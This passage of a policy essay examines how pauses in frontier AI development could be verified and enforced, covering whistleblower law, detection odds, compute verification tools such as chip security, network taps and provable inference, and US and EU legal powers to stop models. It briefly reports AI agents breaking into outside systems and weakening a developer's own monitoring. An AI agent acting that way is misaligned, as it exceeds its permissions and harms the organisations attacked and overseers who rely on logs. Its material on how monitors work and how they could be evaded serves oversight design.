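Regular reporting would also be too slow. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) notes that the company publishes risk reports every three to six months, so a 75-day pause could begin and end between two of them. Anthropic has started to publish separate, more frequent reports on model behaviour. The October report describes milder incidents, some on US government websites, but does not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

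California's SB 53 would probably not have sped up the Medicare disclosure. It gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. But the definition of such an incident, as set out in the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, does not seem to include a break-in that hurt nobody. The 15 days also start only when the developer discovers the incident.

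Both developers disclosed these incidents themselves, and none was a deliberate breach by the company. A company that meant to cheat would search its records less eagerly and might not keep them at all. AI agents have also weakened a developer's own monitoring, so a verifier cannot rely on the developer's logs alone.

### What protects a whistleblower

An employee who knows about a breach can report it the same day, without waiting for anyone to search the logs. California's SB 53 gives such employees some protection. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025).

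Under the state's labour code, employers may not retaliate against an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law and reports it to the authorities or to a manager. SB 53 makes this protection much more useful for enforcing a pause, because it requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. If such a company writes its pause into the framework, an employee who reports a breach should be protected. If it announces the pause only in an essay, the employee might have to argue that the essay made a materially false statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk.

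SB 53 also protects employees who report a danger when nobody has broken the law, but only if their job includes handling the risk of critical safety incidents. The danger must come from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An employee who saw colleagues use a paused model for research could rarely show that the use posed such a danger.

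SB 53 has other gaps. According to the Institute for Law & AI, it does not protect contractors, whom frontier companies often hire for safety testing, or outside evaluators. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is trivial for these companies, although a whistleblower can also sue for damages and ask a court to stop the retaliation. The law doesn't cover developers that stay below its compute threshold, even if their models are at the frontier.

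An expert panel convened by California's governor had recommended also protecting contractors and third parties, according to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The article blames late bargaining with industry for the high bar for protection that remains. "Illusion" is too strong, because the law does protect an employee who reports that a company has broken its own published framework. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and inform the board every quarter. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credits the law for this kind of secure channel and for making employers post workers' rights.

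### The dismissals at OpenAI

Much of what a verifier learns comes from ordinary conversations with staff, which whistleblower law was not written to cover. A dispute at OpenAI showed how risky those conversations may seem to staff. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had both worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, Korbak as METR's technical contact.

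OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026), and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose specific reasons or connect the dismissals with METR or Hugging Face.

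Korbak gave a different account. He said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that the company was still developing its policies for the investigation during the investigation itself, and that Korbak had tried to follow them as they stood. Balesni had been negotiating commitments between companies to keep AI models monitorable, and had removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang had been given access to an executive's email for recruiting. She had asked the IT department to end that access, and when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. All three denied leaking information about OpenAI's models to the press.

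The two accounts may conflict less than they appear to. OpenAI could regard Korbak's dealings with METR as mishandling sensitive information, while Korbak regarded them as normal cooperation. Outsiders cannot settle this without knowing what he shared and which rules applied. OpenAI has legitimate secrets, and an employee who works with an evaluator should not be free to share all of them.

But the dismissals could discourage other employees from talking to a verifier even if OpenAI was right about all three. Korbak and colleagues wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. They also worried that the company might use the case to limit METR's access. They asked OpenAI to keep its September promise of employee-like access for evaluators and to state clearly how staff may work with outside organisations. METR still worked with OpenAI after this, testing its monitoring in October.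 With written rules, staff would know what they may say, and OpenAI could show which rule someone had broken.

### What weekly checks can catch

No single check of logs, code or staff is likely to expose a careful breach, but a verifier can repeat it. Suppose each check has a probability p of catching a breach that is going on at the time. If the checks are independent, the chance that at least one of n checks catches it is

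1 − (1 − p)^n.

A 75-day pause leaves time for about eleven weekly checks. If each check has a 5% chance of catching a breach, together they have a 43% chance. If each has a 20% chance, the combined chance rises to 91%.

| Length of pause | Weekly checks | Chance of detection, p = 5% | Chance of detection, p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 | 10% | 36% |
| 60 days | 9 | 37% | 87% |
| 75 days | 11 | 43% | 91% |
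| 90 days | 13 | 49% | 95% |

Weekly checks are too infrequent for a wait as short as Anthropic's 14 days. The table also assumes the breach lasts for the whole pause. If it starts in the sixth week of an eleven-week pause, only six checks remain, and the chance of catching it falls to 26% if each check has a 5% chance of success, or 74% if each has a 20% chance. Early detection matters too, because nobody can undo research the company has already done. At 20% per check, the verifier has a better than even chance of catching the breach within four weeks, but at 5% that takes fourteen weeks, longer than the pause.

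Checks also produce false alarms. A safety tester might use the wrong account, or someone might charge a permitted project to the wrong budget. Suppose each weekly check of a compliant company has a 2% chance of raising an alarm. Over an eleven-week pause, five compliant companies would undergo 55 checks, so the verifier should expect 55 × 0.02 = 1.1 false alarms. The chance of at least one is 67%.

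How seriously to take an alarm depends on how common cheating is. Suppose one company in ten is cheating. If a check catches a cheat 20% of the time, an alarm at a particular company means a 53% chance that it is cheating:

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.02) ≈ 0.53.

If the check catches a cheat only 5% of the time, the figure is 22%. A second, independent alarm at the same company would raise the two figures to 92% and 41%. A first alarm therefore justifies interviews and a closer look at the records, but it would be a poor reason for anyone to accuse the company publicly or for its rivals to abandon their own pauses.

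### Why checks may fail together

These calculations treat each check as an independent chance to catch the breach, but real checks often share a weakness. If every check relies on the same log, and the company runs the paused model on a server that does not write to that log, they will all miss the breach.

Suppose half of all breaches are careless, with a 38% chance of detection each week, and half are well hidden, with a 2% chance. The average is 20%, but eleven weekly checks would catch only about 60% of breaches, compared with 91% if every breach had a 20% chance of detection each week. Almost all the missed breaches would be well-hidden ones, which are probably the most deliberate.

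Even weak evidence of a different kind helps much more than further checks of the same kind, which would add little. Suppose the verifier also interviews staff each week, and each round has a 5% chance of revealing a breach, however well the company has hidden it from the logs. The overall chance of detection then rises from 60% to 77%. If the log checks were independent of one another, the same interviews would raise it only from 91% to 95%. This is a strong reason to combine logs with interviews, budgets and customers' records. It is also a reason not to rely on one AI model to review everything, particularly if the developer under review built it.

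A single event can also discourage every potential whistleblower at once. If 50 employees know about a breach and each has a 2% chance of reporting it during the pause, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. If a widely discussed dismissal halves each employee's chance of reporting, that falls to about 40%. If AI agents do most of the research and only five employees know about the breach, the chance of a report is about 10%, even if each still has a 2% chance of reporting it. Scher expects AI systems to take over much of this research within the next several years, and once they can do it without human experts, a secret project would need only computing power.

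## Detecting a breach from computing hardware

A secret project may need few people, but it can't train a frontier model without many chips. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at best, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. At this rate, a run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law, takes about 69 million chip-hours. To finish it within a 75-day pause, a company would need about 39,000 H100s running continuously, and the chips alone would draw up to 27 megawatts. The company would need fewer of the newer chips, but still thousands. A verifier can count the chips, find the buildings that house them and meter their electricity.

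In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe how governments could check compliance with AI rules by accounting for all large-scale use of AI chips. They chose chips because electricity has too many other uses, while data and algorithms take up very little space. They define large-scale use as thousands of high-end chips working for several months, which would include a hidden frontier training run but probably not a research team's quiet use of a paused model.

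Under their scheme, a company declares its large clusters of chips and what it did with them. The declarations go to secured machines that release only the result of a check, so the verifier never holds the company's code or model weights. The verifier then has to establish four things:

1. The chips did the work that the company declared.
2. That work complied with the rules.
3. The declared chips did no other large-scale work.
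4. The company has no undeclared clusters.

If all four are true, a large-scale breach is impossible.

### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues propose six "layers" of verification, three that depend mainly on hardware and three that depend mainly on people. Each layer could in principle establish all four points on its own.

Security features in AI chips would give the most direct evidence. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software could record each job and sign the record with a key that the chip's owner can't read. The signed records could show which model produced an output, or which code and data produced a model. Manufacturers could deal with hidden clusters by building chips that stop working unless the verifier renews a licence, though this would also let the verifier shut down a compliant company.

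Some AI chips already have versions of these features, but Baker and colleagues doubt that those versions would withstand a determined attack by the chip's owner. Individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security of chips from leading companies. Manufacturers would have to design simpler, dedicated security hardware, let outside experts attack it and then build it into their best chips. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

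Network taps are separate devices that copy a random sample of the data passing between chips or servers. Analysts compare the sample with the traffic that the declared work should produce, which could show that a cluster ran that work and no other large job. Engineers could add some taps to existing data centres. But the fastest links run through proprietary equipment, sometimes in the same package as the chip, so complete coverage would require manufacturers to redesign that equipment. Taps placed further away miss much of the traffic, and verifiers cannot use encrypted data without the key. Researchers still need a reliable way to analyse what the taps record.

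Analogue sensors measure physical signs such as power draw, temperature and electromagnetic emissions. A verifier can use them to estimate how much work the chips did, then have a trusted computer rerun part of the declared work to check that it was real. Sensors are simpler than taps, but precise measurements might require one for every chip, or millions of sensors. The verifier would also need tamper-proof enclosures and its own secured computers. A small breach could go undetected if it fell within the margin of error, and a company might forge records that pass the rerun.

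Taps and sensors can't detect an undeclared cluster. To address this, Baker and colleagues propose either tracking random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction or putting chips in tamper-proof servers that run only compliant work.

The other three layers, all in Scher's catalogue, are whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. They can reveal any kind of breach and need little new technology. Baker and colleagues propose letting employees see some of their employer's declarations in confidence, so that they can recognise false ones. Whistleblowing fails if only a few loyal people know the truth, and interviews are less reliable if staff can lie well. Intelligence agencies don't need the company's cooperation, but good counterintelligence can defeat them, and other countries may be unable to check their reports.

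### When one layer fails

If a company defeats the security features on its chips and deletes the record of a forbidden training run, the run will still have drawn power and sent data between servers. The company would also have needed people to find a flaw and tamper with the chips, and any of them might talk. If a breach has a 40% chance of getting past each of three independent layers of detection, it has a 6.4% chance of getting past all three.

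Baker and colleagues call their layers "largely independent", but some could still fail together. The designs for taps and sensors, for instance, both rely on trusted computers to analyse the data. If both used the same computers, somebody who compromised them could defeat two layers at once, which would raise the chance of escape in the example to 16%. A verifier should therefore use different suppliers and different computers for the two layers, even though this costs more.

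Extra layers of verification also add little if they all cover the same sites. If a verifier has a 90% chance of detecting forbidden work in declared data centres but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden one, a company that intends to cheat will build a hidden one.

### Accounting for chips and their hours

To check how a company used its computing hardware, a verifier counts its chips and multiplies by the hours in the period to get the available chip-hours. It then estimates how many chip-hours the declared work needed and compares the two totals. A company with 100,000 H100s has 180 million chip-hours in a 75-day pause. Suppose serving customers accounts for 120 million, safety testing for 30 million, and idle time and maintenance for 21 million. The remaining 9 million, or 5%, are unexplained.

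Those 9 million chip-hours are enough for about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, which is more than the lower threshold of 10^25 that Anthropic wants in law. If the verifier's measurements are accurate only to within 5%, a company could hide a run of that size. At 1%, it could hide a run of about 2.6 × 10^24 operations.

A company could also exaggerate how much computing its permitted work needed. If it declared 120 million chip-hours for serving customers but needed only 100 million, it could use the other 20 million for something else. Baker and colleagues suggest looking for declared jobs that ran more slowly than they should have or used more power than they needed. To judge that, the verifier needs a good model of how efficiently each kind of job can run on each kind of chip, which they list among the problems researchers still have to solve.

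### Telling training from ordinary use

Inference, or running a trained model to produce answers, leaves different physical traces from pretraining. In pretraining, thousands of chips work in step and repeatedly exchange updates to the model, so their power use tends to rise and fall together and heavy traffic flows between them. The workload of chips that serve customers follows demand, which changes over the day. A full update to a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, is a terabyte, while an answer of 1,000 tokens is a few kilobytes.

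A verifier could use such patterns to sort a data centre's work into broad types without seeing its content, a technique known as workload classification. Research on this is at an early stage. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a May meeting hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, describes initial measurements of AI chips' power signatures. It also points out that coarse measurements can be an advantage because they reveal fewer commercial secrets.

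Measurements of computing hardware are too coarse to enforce a rule against one particular kind of training. Reinforcement learning is especially hard to detect because much of it consists of a model attempting tasks, which is inference. The clearest difference from ordinary inference is that the chips making the attempts regularly receive new weights, but a company could make this less visible by sending the weights less often or compressing them. Companies are also getting better at spreading training over many smaller clusters. Activity that looks like training therefore justifies a closer inspection, but its absence doesn't prove that nobody is training.

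The distinction also affects which pauses a verifier can check. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes inference-only verification, which would establish that the monitored chips run only permitted models, from training verification, which would check that any training stays within agreed limits. Inference-only verification suits a pause on all training, while training verification is harder but allows some training to continue. Lui warns against putting most of the field's effort into inference alone. The pauses that Amodei and annawang propose lend some support to her warning, because both would let a company go on training during the pause.

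### Recomputing a sample of the work

A verifier can check what chips did by repeating a little of it. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* and *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describe a design that works roughly as follows:

1. Network taps record what goes into and comes out of the company's machines.
2. The company keeps the records and gives the verifier signed hashes of them, so it can't change a record later without detection.
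3. The verifier picks a random sample.
4. The company loads those records, and the model it says it used, into a secure computer with no outside connection.
5. The computer reruns the work and reports only whether the results match.

The company must not know in advance which records the verifier will choose. The chance of detection grows with the number of mislabelled requests and the number of weekly checks. If the verifier tests one request in 1,000, a company that mislabels 3,000 requests has about a 95% chance of being caught.

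An honest company's results may also fail to match, because chips round numbers and can get slightly different totals when they add the same numbers in a different order. At the May workshop, Roy Rinberg of Harvard University presented a prototype that deals with this problem for inference. *TOPLOC* instead compares compact fingerprints of the model's internal calculations and allows for small differences between machines. In its tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms. However, a company trying to cheat might design its substitute model to produce matching fingerprints.

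Training is harder to recompute. The verifier can rerun a randomly chosen stretch of training from one saved checkpoint and check whether the result is close to the next checkpoint. But a company may be able to construct a plausible series of checkpoints without doing the training it claims, and researchers need further tests to catch such forgeries.

### Proving which model produced an output

Cryptography can let a verifier check an output without rerunning the model or seeing its weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. It can then prove that the committed model generated each answer. The proof is "zero-knowledge", meaning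 that it reveals nothing else about the weights. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with pacing rules.

The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for any one token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports the costs:

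| Step | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | About 39 minutes, once for roughly 16 million requests |
| Producing proofs | About 110 tokens a second on one H100 |
| Size of the proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 MB |
| Checking that proof | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 on one |
| Overhead compared with running the model normally | About 72 times per chip, or 94 times under the heaviest load |

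This is a large improvement. As recently as February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) put the best zero-knowledge methods at thousands of times slower than normal inference. An overhead of 72 times is still far too high to prove every answer, but a verifier can demand proofs for a random sample. This table assumes that all requests are about the same length.

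| Requests proved | Extra computing | Mislabelled requests that give a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 72% | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.2% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.7% | About 30,000 |

If 100 researchers each made 300 mislabelled requests a day, even the cheapest option would probably catch them within a day or so. The weekly checks of people and records described earlier would take much longer.

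Pogorelec notes that FlashProve exists as a paper, a formally proved protocol and running code, and that the team does not promise that the three agree exactly. Somebody has to check by hand that they do. According to *Sable* (2026), which presents a rival system, FlashProve also replaces the model with a version that calculates in whole numbers. A provider would have to serve that version for the proofs to cover what its users receive. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would leak a secret model's weights, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

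*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to prove that an answer came from a particular model, with the model run as companies normally run it. In tests on five models, the method never rejected an honest calculation. But one demonstration, on a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, took 450 seconds of GPU time. Part of the argument that the proofs leak nothing is also unfinished.

### Checking a paused model

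Suppose a company pauses a model but secretly trains its successor in a declared data centre. If the pause forbids all training, a verifier should be able to detect a large run from chip-hours, power patterns and network traffic together. If the company is allowed to train other models, the verifier has to find out which model the chips were training, and the tools for that are the least developed.

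The researchers could retrain the paused model slightly, so that it no longer matches a registered hash, and run it under an older model's name. Sampled recomputation or proofs would detect this because they require each answer to come from an approved model. The altered copy would fail the test even if the verifier had never seen it.

The test covers only the requests that the company has recorded, though, and a few unmonitored chips can process many tokens. FlashProve's figures imply that eight H100s can process about 63,000 tokens a second, or 5.5 billion a day, when running Llama 4 Maverick normally. Even if a frontier model needed 100 times as many chips for the same work, it would need only 800, or 0.8% of the 100,000 in the earlier example. Chip accounting with a 5% margin would miss them. Baker and colleagues suggest that on-chip features and taps might do better by keeping a model's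 weights encrypted so that only monitored chips can decrypt them.

Amodei's waiting period is hard to verify for a different reason. It bans research use but apparently not sales. The same chips could serve a customer's request and then a researcher's, and the verifier couldn't tell them apart by power use or traffic. A proof would confirm that the new model produced both answers, but to find a breach, the verifier would need to know who sent each request and why.

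*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* aims to check how a model is used as well as which model it is. In principle, a program inside the secure computer could read a sample of prompts and report only those that look like forbidden research, but it would face the same borderline cases as a human reader. No hardware will record a safety tester remembering a useful idea from a permitted session and using it in later research.

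A stricter rule that let only safety testers use the new model would be easier to check. The company could confine the model's weights to a small set of monitored chips that nobody else can reach, and the verifier would have far fewer prompts to read. But the company could not sell the model during the wait, and being able to do so is one of the attractions of Amodei's version.

### What is ready

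| Tool | State in late 2026 | Main work remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Usable now | Protecting staff and reaching small, loyal teams |
| Confidential computing, which runs encrypted work inside a protected part of a chip | Available on some chips | Handling the largest models and resisting physical attacks |
| Recomputation of inference | Prototype | Secure computers and complete records |
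| Provable inference | Prototype | Lower cost and support for normal ways of running models |
| Power classification | Early experiments | Greater precision and resistance to disguise |
| Network taps and full chip accounting | Designs and early development | Suitable devices, better analysis and installation at scale |
| Verification of training | Early research | A reliable method that keeps trade secrets |

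Developers have published few dates for the rest. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes real-time proofs for frontier models as increasingly plausible "in coming years". Brundage and colleagues thought the highest level of audit they propose, which includes hardware checks, might be ready in late 2027. Brundage also co-wrote the six-layer report, which makes progress depend on funding, pilot projects and attempts to break the tools, and gives no overall date. Some parts could take longest because manufacturers would have to redesign chips and data centres would have to install them.

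Testing whether the tools can be broken is especially important, because a check that works on honest companies may fail against one trying to evade it. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the hardware developer Amodo, calls for a separate team of attackers to control the test plan and publish the results, including the failures.

For now, enforcing a complete halt to training would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites, according to David (in Somerville) (2026) in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a survey by a self-described non-expert. Better verification tools would allow the data centres to go back to serving customers while the halt continued.

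## Legal powers to hold back a model

Shutting down a data centre or keeping a finished model off the market takes legal authority, which private evaluators such as METR lack. US officials have several ways to examine a frontier model, but Congress has passed no law designed to let them stop one. In June 2026 officials used export controls to take two models off the market. Bills in Congress would create a defined power to do this. They differ over who may use it, what that person must first establish, how long a stop lasts and the penalty for ignoring it.

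### The executive order and CAISI's agreements

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It created a voluntary scheme for testing new models. The director of the National Security Agency, the US electronic intelligence service, uses classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", organisations that the developer and the government choose together for early access.

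Officials had earlier considered a 90-day review, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out that public release usually follows the partner phase, so the total delay can exceed 30 days. But the government can't make a developer take part, and the order gives it no power to block a release when the 30 days end.

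The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance. Just Security, a law and policy forum, argues that the president could not have created such a system without a statute, and that courts would have stopped him if he had tried. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* notes that the order still creates something a mandatory system would need, a government test for when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. That test covers only cyber abilities, so a model that was unusually good at designing pathogens or at AI research would not qualify on those grounds.

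Outsiders know little about how the scheme works. CBS News reported that the administration finished the detailed framework in early August (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*), but found in September that the framework had not been published (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unknown which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters to testers such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

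The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models under separate voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first of these in August 2024, when the centre was called the US AI Safety Institute. The agreements give CAISI access to major new models before and after release. CAISI can tell a developer what it found but cannot delay the release.

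### Export controls as a stop order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. Three days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to both models. Officials had reportedly found ways to bypass the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). The controls were aimed at foreign access, but they forced Anthropic to shut the models down.

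The US Commerce Department lifted the export restrictions on 30 June after reviewing the national security concerns, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). Anthropic said it would start restoring access the next day (quoted in The Jerusalem Post, *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*). The 18-day stop was closer to a recall than to a pre-deployment pause, since the public already had one of the models.

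OpenAI's next release did involve a pause. On 26 June the company previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and said it had limited the launch at the government's request. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, treats the two episodes as the start of a licensing regime that is voluntary "in name only". *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank friendlier to the technology industry, reached a similar conclusion on the day of OpenAI's preview.

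Both are right about the effect, because after what happened to Anthropic, a developer would be reckless to ignore a request to wait. But a normal licensing system has published standards, deadlines and a route of appeal, and this one has none that an outsider can see. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but worries that an administration that decides in secret could later hold back one company's model and allow a rival's. The government was already fighting Anthropic in court over a separate matter.

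Export controls are also poorly suited to pausing internal use, because they restrict who may receive a technology, especially abroad, rather than what an American company's own researchers do with it.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the president's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight that companies should set up:

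1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during both training and deployment, and keep them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone in the first three layers and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

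The first layer covers training, so the accord, unlike the June order, applies to models that a company never releases. But under the accord, only the company can stop a model. If the auditor reports that the controls have failed, the company's managers and directors decide whether to act, and the accord carries no penalty if they don't.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei described it as only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility". The accord's text is consistent with either view, because it says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

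### The EU AI Act

The European Union has a stronger law in force. Since 2 August 2026, as The Next Web reported that month, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and it can demand access to the model and its source code. It can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled where this is "necessary and appropriate", a much lower standard than imminent catastrophe, and the Act sets no time limit on the restriction. The strictest duties apply to models presumed to pose "systemic risk" because their training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. However, a provider doesn't need the Commission's approval to put a model on the market,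 so the release goes ahead unless the Commission acts to stop it.

The Commission's power over models that are not on the market is disputed. By October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, after agents from both companies broke into outside systems. The Next Web reported that some lawyers think a research exemption excludes such testing from the Act.

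The Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. It covers testing in real-world conditions, but defines this as a planned trial outside the laboratory, and nobody at OpenAI planned to test agents on Hugging Face's servers. The Commission might argue that the Act applies because about 5% of the agents in that attack ran on a version of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had begun to release in June, but that argument would not apply to the unreleased prototype that did most of the damage.

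The Act's preamble creates a similar difficulty for internal use. A company's own model does not count as on the market if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. It is debatable whether AI research qualifies, because the company uses that research to make its next product. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as early as December, which may force the Commission to take a position on this question.

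### California and New York

California's SB 53 requires the large developers it covers to follow their published risk frameworks, publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it, and regularly send the state's emergency office summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The attorney general could therefore penalize a company for breaking a pause it had written into its framework, but nobody in the state government can order a pause.

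New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act in 2025 that would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor removed that ban and brought the law close to California's. The amended law, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois passed its own transparency law, SB 315, in early 2026.

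### Certification and standards

By June, Amodei no longer thought transparency laws like these were enough. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares frontier models to aeroplanes and proposes rules modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration's. A qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block or reverse a release if the risks were unacceptable.

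The comparison with aviation doesn't settle whether a model could be released if nobody had decided whether it was safe. A new type of airliner can't carry passengers until its maker has shown that it meets the standard. Amodei writes that models should meet "high standards of safety", which suggests the same rule. But his more detailed list would let the government block a model that someone has found dangerous, so a model could go ahead if testers ran out of time or disagreed. The June proposal also covers only release, though he added limits on internal use in his November essay.

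Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded standards body in July. Its specialists could revise tests much faster than Congress can amend a statute. But a standard can stop a release only if companies have agreed to be bound by it or a law makes it compulsory.

### The FRONTIER Act's private auditors

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would have private auditors examine models but give the secretary of commerce the power to stop a model.

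The auditors, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), would need a licence from the Commerce Department. Every "very large" developer would have to hire one. To count as very large, a company must have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years. The IVO would examine the dangers of internal use as well as release.

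An IVO would have much firmer rights than METR has at Anthropic. The developer would have to give it timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems, or pay up to $1 million a day. The IVO would report at least every six months, to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften a report first. The developer could redact the public version, but an official could review a redaction that looked too broad. Under its current terms with METR, Anthropic decides such disputes itself.

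The IVO would judge whether the developer had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as precautions good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is an odd standard for a safety auditor, because a model that might cure several diseases could pass with more risk than a less useful model would be allowed, and an expert in cyber risk has no special skill in valuing the cures.

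If the IVO finds a weakness, it recommends a correction. The developer has 14 days to explain what it will do, and the IVO then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is adequate. The bill itself does not penalise a developer for rejecting the advice, although it requires the Commerce Department to write rules on when correction is mandatory. The IVO has to refer a case to the secretary only if it finds an "imminent catastrophic risk", and it then has 72 hours to do so.

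The system would also start slowly. The department would have 180 days to write licensing rules, and the duty to hire an IVO would begin one year after the department licensed the first IVO able to take clients. If the bill became law in March 2027 and the department used all 180 days, the duty could not begin before late August 2028, and the first report might not arrive until early 2029.

### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

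The secretary's power to stop a model has no such delay built in. It covers development, release and internal use, and works in stages:

1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk and issues a provisional order. The developer normally gets a chance to fix the problem first, unless there is no time. The order lasts at most 45 days.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing before the secretary or an official the secretary appoints. The secretary must decide within 30 days of the request.
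3. The secretary can then issue a final order with written reasons. It lasts 90 days and is renewable for up to 90 days at a time, each time on a new finding.
4. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. Except on constitutional grounds, no court can review a provisional order before then.

A model could therefore be off limits for up to 135 days before the first renewal. Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day. A single violation lasting 75 days could cost a company $750 million, but a company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in about $10 billion in that time. The criminal penalty, up to ten years in prison for anyone who wilfully breaks an order, is probably the stronger deterrent.

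Several details of this power suit a pause well. An order can apply to particular people or purposes, so the secretary could forbid AI research with a model while allowing safety testing. An order also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on the original's outputs. A company therefore could not escape it by retraining the model slightly, as it could if the rule identified the model by a hash of its weights.

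The bill's definitions are less well suited. It defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the secretary could not issue an order against anything smaller. Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below that threshold, so an order could not cover some models at or near the frontier. Under the bill, officials must adjust the threshold to match the danger and take better algorithms into account, but they can only raise it, even though better algorithms are a reason to lower it.

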